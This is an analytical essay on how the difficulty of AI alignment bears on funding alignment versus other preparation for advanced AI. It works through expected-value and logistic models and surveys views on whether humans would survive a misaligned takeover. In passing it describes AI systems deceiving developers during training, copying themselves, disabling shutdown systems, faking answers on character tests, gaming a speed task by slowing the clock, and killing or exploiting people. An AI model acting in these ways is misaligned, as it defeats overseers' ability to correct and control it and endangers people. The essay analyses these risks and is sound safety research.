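# How the difficulty of AI alignment affects the priority of other work on the arrival of advanced AI

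## Misalignment, takeover and other work on the arrival of advanced AI

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. It is one of several ways people prepare for AI more capable than themselves. Other people work on preventing coups that rely on AI, on how to treat AI systems that might have feelings, or on how governments could keep up with much faster technological change.

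Suppose a funder can pay for one more year of a skilled researcher's time, to spend either on alignment or, for instance, on stopping a small group from using AI to seize a government. Which is better seems to depend on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that AI systems will probably end up in control, rules about which humans may command them might not matter. If developers will probably solve alignment anyway, another year of work on it adds little, and it becomes more pressing to settle who commands the AI.

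### Terms

Alignment is difficult to guarantee because developers do not write a modern AI model's goals into it. Instead, as Todd describes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, they feed data through a network of trillions of adjustable numbers and, whenever the output looks right, change the numbers to make similar output more likely. This rewards behaviour that looks right, which is not always the behaviour the developers wanted. In one of Todd's examples, a small case of misalignment, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program run faster and instead slowed the computer's clock a thousandfold, so that the program only seemed faster.

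Alignment difficulty is the amount of research, time and caution it would take to make highly capable AI reliably aligned. It differs from the probability that AI escapes human control, which also depends on how much work developers put into alignment and how slowly they go. That probability could therefore be low even if alignment is hard, or high even if it is fairly easy.

Alignment with somebody's intentions also differs from alignment with what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a dictator who builds an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots. At present, even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. The robots would remove that check while being aligned with their operator.

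Well-meaning developers also have to decide whose instructions count. An AI system might be told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President. If the President then asks for something that may be unconstitutional, the system needs some standard for how confident it must be before it refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, call this problem value loading. They distinguish it from the technical problem of getting a system to follow any target at all. "Aligned" on its own means only that a system does what its developers or users intend. A system aligned with what is morally good has to meet a further standard, and people disagree about what that standard is.

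A misaligned takeover happens when AI systems with unintended goals gain control over the future and humans cannot take it back. In one scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch, a model with unintended goals behaves well during training, and perhaps for some time afterwards, because its developers would correct it if it behaved badly. Later it copies itself widely and compromises the systems that could shut it down. By the time anyone discovers the deception, a takeover is hard to prevent.

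In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, illegitimate control of a country or the world. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a state that trains its military AI to be loyal to the head of state instead of the law. The head of state then uses the AI to stage a coup. The AI in this example is aligned in the narrow sense, since it does what its operator wants.

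Lock-in means that an outcome, a set of values or a regime becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. A regime could, for example, save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce stays loyal. Either sort of takeover could lead to lock-in, but lock-in can also happen without one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention treaties that AI systems might enforce indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them.

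Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Todd suggests picturing the most capable person one knows thinking sixty times faster, so that a minute is like an hour to them. This person can also copy themselves instantly, and whatever one copy learns, the others can learn too.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress take years or less. To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They suggest this would be equivalent to a century of ordinary technological change during which everyone is awake for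 only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their case for taking this seriously starts from two trends. Each year, AI models become roughly ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends lasted until AI contributed as much research effort as all human researchers, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year from then on. In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. This figure allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well. In their conservative projection, research effort grows only about fivefold a year, which still amounts to a ten-million-fold rise over the decade.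 They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if countries and companies do not agree to slow down. The margin is large, but the projection extends the trends far beyond the period in which anyone has measured them.

### Challenges other than alignment

Progress at that speed would force many hard-to-reverse decisions on people in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges, and they set a numerical bar for the term. How people handle the development must change the expected value of the future (its average value, weighted by probability) by at least 0.1%. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. AI takeover is itself a grand challenge in this sense. The list also includes:

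- Destructive technologies: engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones or vastly larger nuclear arsenals could make a global catastrophe more likely.
- Power concentration: a country, a company or even one person could come to hold almost all power, partly because AI workers and soldiers would replace people who can refuse orders.
- Value lock-in: surveillance, permanently loyal AI and binding commitments could let a group fix its values in place.
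- Digital minds: societies will have to decide on the welfare and rights of AI systems without knowing whether those systems are conscious.
- Space governance: whoever first claims resources in the Solar System, or other star systems, might hold them indefinitely.
- Epistemic disruption: AI could make persuasion and propaganda much stronger, although it could also check facts and improve forecasts and advice.
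- Sharing abundance: very fast growth could make everybody far richer, or it could enrich only the owners of capital and land.

Two further entries are less often discussed as fields of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "new competitive pressures" to cover races that reward whoever takes the most risks, as well as a slow handover in which people pass one function after another to more competent AI until they have little influence left. This handover is not a misaligned takeover as defined above, since every AI system involved might be doing what its user asked. The final entry is "unknown unknowns". Someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the most important developments, and the same is probably true now.

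Work on the arrival of advanced AI whose main aim is not alignment can be called preparation. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) draws nearly the same boundary, leaving out projects that are primarily about controlling AI or aligning it to human intentions. Its categories overlap with the list above, but they also include cooperation between AI systems, as well as "backup plans", which are attempts to give AI systems somewhat better dispositions in case developers fail to align them.

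Some work is hard to classify because it addresses both misalignment and human takeover. 80,000 Hours counts alignment audits among the promising safeguards against power concentration because they might reveal that someone has trained a model to advance that person's own interests. The audits look for a model's hidden aims, which is useful whether those aims arose by accident in training or somebody put them there. Value loading can also address both problems. A developer who decides that a model should refuse to help with a power grab is choosing a target for alignment and addressing the risk of human takeover.

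### What one more year of work achieves

Whether a problem should get the next year of work depends on more than its size. A common approach is to consider its importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each quantitatively, calling the first two scale and solvability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the remaining problem one would expect to solve by doubling the effort on it. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already receives. It matters because one extra person adds 2% to a field of 50 people but 0.1% to a field of 1,000.

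Together the factors give an estimate of marginal value, the good done by one more unit of work given the work already under way:

marginal value ≈ importance × share solved by doubling the effort ÷ people already working

Take two imaginary problems, with "good" in arbitrary units.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 5% |
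| People already working on it | 1,000 | 50 |
| Good done by doubling the effort | 100 | 10 |
| Good done per added person | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Problem A is five times as important as Problem B and twice as tractable, but it already has twenty times as many people working on it, so an additional person does twice as much good on Problem B.

That advantage shrinks as people act on it. The first people to arrive take the best opportunities, and 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of effort solves about the same amount. If 50 more people join Problem B, the next doubling takes another 100 people and still yields 10 units, or 0.1 per person, which is no better than Problem A. The best problem for one more year of work can therefore differ from the best one for a thousand more years.

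The staffing figures in the example are close to real ones. Todd estimates that around 1,000 people do research on alignment and control (keeping AI systems in check), and that the number directly focused on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power is in the tens. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full time. There are no comparable counts for importance and tractability, and the table's figures for those are invented. So few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled power concentration that 80,000 Hours finds it hard to tell how tractable the problem is.

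Even the staffing comparison needs some care, because 80,000 Hours points out that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing AI-enabled coups with the whole of alignment could make coups look more pressing for the same reason, so it might be fairer to compare them with one promising line of alignment research.

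Indirect effort also complicates judgments of neglectedness. Courts, legislatures and civil society groups have long worked against concentrated power without AI in mind, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such effort out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under tractability, reasoning that extra direct work achieves less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

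Personal fit also matters when a researcher, rather than a funder, is deciding how to spend a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, which is easily enough to reverse a twofold difference like the one in the table.

The difficulty of alignment affects how much of the alignment problem another year of work would solve. It may also affect how much other problems matter, if a misaligned takeover would wipe out the gains from solving them.

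## The argument for putting alignment first, and its arithmetic

Some people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, but before they reply they set out the reasoning as a sceptic might put it:

1. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and the other challenges become irrelevant.
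2. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges.
3. Either way, only alignment needs work now, and the rest can wait until aligned superintelligence exists.

They call the outlook behind this argument "all or nothing" and say it is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this outlook, humanity either loses power permanently or gains a tool for solving all its other problems.

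### How the argument works

Together, the two premises imply that preparation is useless whether or not alignment succeeds, so the argument holds for any value of p, the probability of misaligned takeover. Even if p is only 1%, by this reasoning aligned AI would do the preparatory work later, and do it better, in the other 99% of cases. An argument based only on the difficulty of alignment, without the claim that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems, depends heavily on p.

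The claim about misaligned AI is plausible for most of the grand challenges. After a misaligned takeover, nobody would be left to enforce a treaty on asteroid mining or a law against AI-assisted coups. But the claim is too strong if some benefits of preparation outlast a takeover or come before it.

The claim about aligned AI is clearly right for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make it much faster, a chemist who searches by hand for promising compounds today will make a difference only in the years before that happens, because the AI's discoveries will then far outnumber the chemist's. But even if AI is able to solve every other problem, the claim extends to all of them only if whoever controls the AI wants them solved and solutions are still possible by the time it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that at least one of these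 conditions fails for several of the grand challenges.

The conclusion also assumes that work on alignment makes a difference, which the premises don't establish. If p were 99% whatever anybody did, or if developers were going to solve alignment without any help, an extra alignment researcher would achieve as little as an extra researcher on space governance.

Someone can agree that a misaligned takeover would make preparation pointless and still give preparation priority over alignment. They might do so if they put p, the chance of a takeover, at 5% and doubt that aligned AI would settle who holds power or how people treat digital minds. The chance of a takeover then reduces the expected value of preparation by only a twentieth. In the other 95% of cases, how well people have prepared could decide how good the future is. Alignment work, meanwhile, can reduce the risk of a takeover by at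 most five percentage points.

The physicist Michael Nielsen does not expect alignment to solve the other problems raised by advanced AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than AI escaping control. An AI that faithfully follows instructions does not remove that danger, since some users will want weapons. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, although well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, funding that work could make the future worse.

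### Three meanings of "hard"

Once someone doubts that aligned AI would solve everything else, the choice between alignment and preparation depends partly on how hard alignment is. People can mean at least three things by "alignment is hard":

- The technical problem needs a lot of work.
- A misaligned takeover is likely, so p is high.
- Extra work would lower p a lot, so the field needs more people.

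Each of these claims can be true without the others, but it is easy to infer the last from the first, as in "alignment is hard, so more people should work on it".

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates technical difficulty from the probability of failure. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers, or how much performance developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning readable. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid losing control. To find the overall probability of failure, one multiplies the probability of facing each problem profile by the probability of failing on it, then adds up the results.

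For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard. If developers would fail 10% of the time on the easy version and 70% on the hard one, p is 40%. If they then became careful enough to fail only 30% of the time on the hard version, p would fall to 20%, even though the technical problem would be just as difficult.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover vary widely for this reason. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk at 7% in a scenario with strong international cooperation and at 75% in one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent takeover. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how little we can infer about the risk from technical difficulty alone.

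A takeover could be likely even if alignment were easy. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, charted views on how difficult alignment is, using building a steam engine to represent one of the easier possibilities. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably die even in that case. In one scenario, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it takes time and a competitor might build one first. In another, methods that worked on one model fail on a more capable one. The developers could fix the fault with some tinkering, but the new model passes their tests and escapes before they can.

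Dickens is replying to Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and expects developers to cope if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Both are discussing the case where the technical problem is easy, so much of their disagreement is about how developers and governments would behave. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is that misaligned AI would still have a 10% chance of causing human extinction if alignment were easy and the methods carried over to superintelligence.

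Conversely, governments might recognise that alignment is very hard and stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. Carlsmith calls this sort of outcome "costly non-failure", because humanity keeps control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

The table sets out some imaginary cases.

| Case | Technical work needed | p | Effect of more technical research on p |
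|---|---|---|---|
| Developers know an easy method but skip it in a race | Little | High | Small |
| Alignment is hard, and governments prevent dangerous development | Much | Low | Small |
| Alignment is hard, but researchers are close to a method that developers would use | Much | Middling | Large |
| Alignment is decades away, and superintelligence is due next year | Much | Very high | Small |

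In the racing case, more research achieves little because the developers already have a method, but getting them to slow down could achieve a great deal. Carlsmith lists three factors that affect whether developers keep control: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and restraint in building more capable systems. When comparing alignment work with preparation, it makes sense to count as alignment work anything mainly aimed at lowering p, including efforts to slow development. Otherwise, someone could mistake a low return on technical research for evidence that nobody can change p.

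### A model of the choice

A small model shows how much p matters. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar one to compare preventing catastrophes with improving the futures in which humanity survives.

expected value = (1 − p) × v + p × m

Here v is the average value of a future without a misaligned takeover (an "aligned future"), and m is the average value of a future with one. Both use a scale on which 1 is the value of the best feasible future and 0 is the value of a future in which all life from Earth has died out. Forethought takes "best feasible" to mean the 99.99th percentile of the futures one thinks possible, so it is extraordinarily good but not fanciful.

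If a year of alignment work lowers p by a, it moves that much probability from futures worth m to futures worth v:

gain from alignment work = a × (v − m)

If a year of preparation raises v by b, the improvement counts only if there is no misaligned takeover:

gain from preparation = b × (1 − p)

Suppose an aligned future would be half as good as the best feasible one (v = 0.5) and a misaligned future would be worth nothing (m = 0). Suppose also that a year of alignment work lowers p, the probability of misalignment, by one percentage point, and that a year of preparation raises v by the same amount (a = b = 0.01). If p is 10%, expected value starts at 0.45. Alignment work lowers p to 9%, which raises expected value by 0.005 to 0.455. Preparation raises v to 0.51, which raises expected value by 0.009 to 0.459. Preparation therefore does 1.8 times as much good.

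With the other numbers unchanged, the ratio is 1.0 when p is 50%, 0.2 when p is 90% and 0.02 when p is 99%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured a, b or v. The claim that a misaligned takeover makes preparation pointless appears in the model as the factor (1 − p), which reduces the value of preparation by a tenth when p is 10% and by nine tenths when p is 90%. The claim that aligned AI would solve everything else makes b zero, because preparation would then add nothing to an aligned future. The ratio is then zero at every value of p, so someone who accepts both premises can put alignment first without knowing how hard it is.

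When m is zero, expected value is (1 − p) multiplied by v, so the two kinds of work depend on each other. A misaligned takeover would waste the gains from preparation, and alignment work would be wasted if it led only to a future with no value. If both kinds of work add the same number of percentage points, raising the smaller factor does more good. The ratio therefore passes 1 when p is 50% if v is 0.5, and when p is 90% if v is 0.1.

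Forethought thinks v may well be that low. In one of its examples, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and if it does, the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Adding a percentage point to the value of a surviving future then does eight times as much good as adding one to the chance of survival. Across the estimates Forethought considers reasonable, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 99. Forethought's estimate of the chance of survival covers engineered pandemics and other catastrophes as well as misaligned AI, so the figures don't directly compare alignment with preparation.

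### When alignment is nearly hopeless

The assumption so far is that a year of alignment work lowers p by one point whether p starts at 50% or at 99%, which is hard to believe. If p is 99% because superintelligence is due next year and nobody has a workable method, another year of one person's research will almost certainly not be enough. If p is 1%, developers will almost certainly succeed without that research.

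A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, describes this. Suppose alignment succeeds once the total effort on it passes some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. When success is about as likely as failure, there is a fair chance that the threshold is close, so a little more effort could be enough to pass it. Extra effort is less likely to matter when failure is nearly certain, because the threshold is probably far away, or when success is nearly certain, because the threshold has probably been passed already. The probability of success therefore rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top.

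The logistic picture of survival goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in 2022 described humanity as stuck near the bottom of a "logistic success curve". He proposed valuing work by how much it raises the log odds of survival. The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and on a scale that uses their logarithm the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. Work that doubles the odds therefore makes the same progress on this scale wherever it starts, but its effect on the probability varies a good deal:

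| p before the work | p after the odds of survival double | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

Yudkowsky was weighing up efforts to survive, and did not use the curve to compare them with preparation. To make that comparison, suppose that a year of alignment work always raises the log odds of survival by the same small amount, c. Its effect on p is then approximately

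a = c × p × (1 − p)

A year of alignment work lowers p the most when p is 50%, by c/4. Setting b to c/4 makes the two kinds of work equally effective at that point, as they were in the simpler version of the model. The next table uses a c of 0.04, so a year of alignment work lowers p by one percentage point when p is 50%, and a year of preparation always raises v by one percentage point. As before, v is 0.5 and m is 0. The gains are in thousandths of the value of the best feasible future.

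| p | Gain from preparation | Gain from alignment, fixed effect | Ratio | Gain from alignment, logistic effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.51 |

With the logistic curve, the ratio never falls below 0.5, however high p is, because both gains now contain the factor (1 − p). Preparation helps only if humans keep control, and when they are very unlikely to keep control, alignment work is also very unlikely to change that outcome. The shared factor cancels, leaving a ratio of 1 ÷ (2p), which approaches 0.5 as p approaches 100%.

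This weakens the argument from pessimism. Someone who thinks p is 99% might conclude from the simpler version that alignment work does fifty times as much good as preparation. On the logistic curve, it does only about twice as much good, and neither does much. Alignment work achieves about a twenty-fifth of what it would if p were 50%.

For optimists, the logistic curve strengthens the case for preparation. With a fixed effect, preparation can do at most twice as much good as alignment work, because the chance that humans keep control cannot exceed 100%. On the logistic curve, preparation's advantage grows without limit as p falls, because alignment work has less risk left to remove. When p is 1%, preparation does fifty times as much good.

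### Which assumptions drive the numbers

Raising p from 10% to 90% cuts the ratio ninefold in both versions of the model, but a tenfold difference in how much a year of work achieves on each problem would outweigh that. If preparation raised v by ten times as much as in the table, it would do twice as much good as alignment work at a p of 90%, even with a fixed effect. If it raised v by only a tenth as much, alignment work would do more good at a p of 10% in both versions.

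Differences that large are quite possible. Forethought guesses that work on improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. It calls tractability the least certain part of its estimate and the part where its case is most likely to fail. One reason this work may be less tractable is that a company or foundation can pay for alignment research by itself, whereas rules on AI rights or space resources usually need governments to agree.

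Alignment could also become less neglected. Forethought notes that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut a tenth of a percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but if the danger from AI becomes more obvious, a good deal of money and labour could move into alignment. Forethought sees no comparable hidden demand for much of the work on improving futures in which humanity survives.

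The value of an aligned future matters about as much as p. If v is already close to 1, there is little left for preparation to improve. A simple way to include this is to put preparation on a logistic curve too, so that it has most effect when v is 0.5 and less when v is close to 0 or 1. With m at zero, the ratio of preparation to alignment work is then

(1 − v) ÷ p

The comparison is between how far an aligned future would fall short of the best feasible one and the probability p of a misaligned takeover. If v is 0.5, the ratios are the same as before. If v is 0.1, preparation does nine times as much good as alignment work at a p of 10%, and the two are level at 90%. If v is 0.99, a milder form of the claim that aligned AI would solve the other problems, preparation does only a tenth as much good as alignment work even at a p of 10%. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore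 disagree completely about priorities if they differ on how good a future with aligned AI would be.

The floor of 0.5 depends on the shape of the curve. If uncertainty about the threshold followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), very distant thresholds would be less likely than on the logistic curve. The ratio would be 0.45 when p is 90%, 0.30 at 99% and 0.24 at 99.9%. It would keep falling as p rose, though far more slowly than with a fixed effect.

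Forethought prefers another measure, which compares removing one hundredth of the remaining risk of catastrophe with removing one hundredth of the shortfall of a surviving future. In its example, with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, improving the future does 36 times as much good as reducing the risk on this measure, compared with eight times when each number rises by a percentage point. With v at 0.5 in the model, this measure gives preparation a ratio of 9 when p is 10% but only 0.11 when p is 90%. When p is 99%, removing a hundredth of the risk lowers p by nearly a full percentage point, so this measure suits someone who thinks more work would help a lot even when the situation is nearly hopeless.

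The result also depends on whether p and v are correlated. In another example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and a surviving future is worth 10%. But a prevented catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the future saved is worth only 1.9% on average. Preventing catastrophes is therefore about a fifth as valuable as it would be if risk and value were uncorrelated.

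The futures that alignment work saves could instead be better than average. If algorithms much better than today's are possible, AI could become dangerous more suddenly, but a surviving civilisation could also do more with its computers. Forethought finds the argument about badly run worlds stronger, though it acknowledges that this is debatable.

Finally, alignment work might change v, and preparation might change p. Nielsen's worry about alignment research is an example of the first. With p at 10% and v at 0.5, alignment work that lowered p by one percentage point would do more harm than good if it also lowered v by more than about 0.0055, for instance by bringing dangerous capabilities closer.

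Preparation could also make a takeover less likely. Carlsmith thinks that trustworthy institutions, good public discussion and the ability to resolve conflicts help a society make AI safe, judge its risks and hold back when necessary. Suppose a project to improve government decisions raises v by one percentage point and also lowers p by half a point. If p is 90% and alignment work has a fixed effect, the project does 0.7 times as much good as a year spent on alignment, and most of that good comes from making a takeover less likely. If the project left p unchanged, it would do only 0.2 times as much good as the year of alignment work.

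## Is other preparation worthless if AI is misaligned?

After a takeover by a misaligned AI, people could no longer enforce their laws and treaties, and they would have little to bargain with. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people in this position to horses. The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910 as cars replaced horses, and many of the remaining horses survive because some people like them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could rearrange their matter and energy into something more useful to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an AI would have a reason to remove any power people still had, because a humanity that had built one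 superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival.

This is a good argument that human institutions would lose their power. But a bad outcome is not enough to make preparation worthless. Even if m, the average value of misaligned futures, were very low, preparation would be useful if it could raise m a little, help people before the takeover, or stop a misaligned AI from taking over at all. And a high m would not make preparation useful in a misaligned future that nothing people did beforehand could change.

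### Would people survive?

MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, there is a more than 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, that the human species still exists after 2100. He gave this estimate in a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026).

Some humans might survive a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because keeping them alive would take few resources. By MacAskill's figures, all of current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the resources in the Solar System, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. An AI seeking power does not need to kill everyone to get it, so it might be enough for a few AI systems to care very slightly about keeping some humans around, whether from nostalgia, to honour a promise made during the takeover, or to run experiments on them.

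Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. On average, Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, which Greenblatt gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. AI systems that expanded their factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. The rest of the risk comes from AI systems that kill people to win or keep power, and from a small chance that they actively want people dead.

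To keep people alive through the industrial expansion, AI systems would probably have to delay it by less than a month and give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to do this. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing one another and could not accept the delay, so the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%. A slight motive would do much less to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might improve the AI systems' chances of winning.

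These two estimates are closer than they look. Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction implies a 75% chance of survival, which is within MacAskill's range, and the species could survive even if billions of people died. They also discuss slightly different events. Greenblatt leaves out cases where AI systems gain power through trades with humans and mostly honor those trades. MacAskill thinks people would feel fairly happy about most cases of disempowerment, though the argument from cost does not rely on this.

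Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with both. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They accept that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but they doubt that an AI would care about people in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives several examples of how slight concern could go wrong. An AI that grants every human wish might destroy humanity the first time someone wishes for it. An AI might care about all animals almost equally, including people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve humans but alter them first, as people who love nature might still remove its parasites.

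In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more than that on minor goals, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He is more worried about war between AI systems. Grabbing resources a few days sooner makes little difference to AI systems as a group, but it could decide which of them wins.

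Much of this disagreement is about what "caring slightly" means. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still give it up for one more galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by a slight motive he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, and he finds it natural that an AI might have one. Humans often have such motives, since even people who care a great deal about consequences would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Any claim that AI systems would resemble humans in this respect is a guess, because those systems do not exist yet, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

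### What survival without control is worth

People who disagree about whether humanity would survive an AI takeover often agree that losing control would be a disaster either way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if humanity lived in a "terrarium" while AI used the rest of the universe for something worthless, that would be a cosmic tragedy. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if everyone lives, and doubts that most people should act differently on AI if the chance of extinction were 90% rather than 10%. MacAskill thinks AI would spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity, which would make AI safety about who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

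These judgments depend on giving weight to the far future. If value is proportional to the resources spent on good things, and survivors receive a billionth of those available, their future is worth about a billionth of the best feasible one. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, a takeover that spares everyone is vastly better than one that does not.

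Even so, a high chance of survival does not by itself make preparation more useful. It raises m, which mainly reduces the value of alignment work. If v, the value of an aligned future, is 0.5, lowering p by one percentage point is worth 0.005 when m is zero but only 0.003 when m is 0.2. Preparation that helps only in aligned futures has the same absolute value whatever m is. Preparation is useful after a takeover only if it changes whether people survive or what their lives are like.

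### Backup plans

Some proposals aim at exactly this. In the part of Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) on backup plans, the researcher Lukas Finnveden asks which traits people should want in an AI that they have failed to align, and how they might still influence them. Among the candidates are:

- Lack of spite: the AI does not value frustrating what others want.
- Diminishing returns to resources: each extra unit matters less to the AI than the one before, which makes compromise more attractive.
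- A cooperative way of making decisions: the AI sees reasons to treat others well even when they cannot directly reward it.
- Some concern for humans getting what they want: the AI leaves people a small utopia, perhaps the Solar System, and uses everything else for its own ends.

The first three could improve how the AI treats other powerful parties, which might include alien civilisations, rival AI systems, or humans who still have a chance of winning after AI has escaped control. In that last case, a settlement could leave both sides better off than a war.

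Finnveden suggests that developers who fail at alignment might still be able to control these traits, because the traits might be easier to produce. Perhaps it is very unnatural for a capable AI to let people correct it, while a lack of spite is common and depends on something simple. For example, AI systems are plausibly more likely to become spiteful if they train only on games where one player's gain is another's loss. Researchers could vary the training data and methods, measure how the resulting models behave, and check whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

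Finnveden has several doubts about this. Developers can train a model to behave well in situations they can create, but they cannot easily create a situation in which humans have really lost control. They could train several models in different ways and deploy the one that does best on tests of character, but a model might recognise the tests and fake its answers. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort" that would always be likely to fail. He also doubts that developers who cannot make an AI safe could give it a large share of human values, because those values seem complex. All these plans would be much worse than successful alignment.

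As Yudkowsky and Soares describe, giving an AI some concern for people could also backfire. If it cares about them in slightly the wrong way, it has a reason to keep and alter them that an indifferent AI lacks. Trying to prevent spite seems safer in this respect, because an attempt that falls short would be less likely to give the AI a new reason to interfere with people.

Work on digital minds might help even if a misaligned AI takes over. Finnveden suggests that an AI that has absorbed a sense of justice could be kinder to humans if they had tried to protect the welfare of AI systems. This is unlikely, because the AI would have to value reciprocity and still be misaligned enough to take over, but pursuing it takes no extra effort if people already have other reasons to do the work.

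### Suffering under uncontrolled AI

Enough suffering could make a misaligned future worse than an empty one, which would give it a negative value in the model.

Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that AI policy has largely overlooked the danger that uncontrolled, misaligned AI might cause suffering. It might exploit people as a resource, hurt them to enforce obedience or deter others, retaliate against them, or cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else. They don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to harm humans, and puts the chance of such a wish leading to many deaths at perhaps 8%. But he notes that an AI might carry out threats that leave people worse off than dead.

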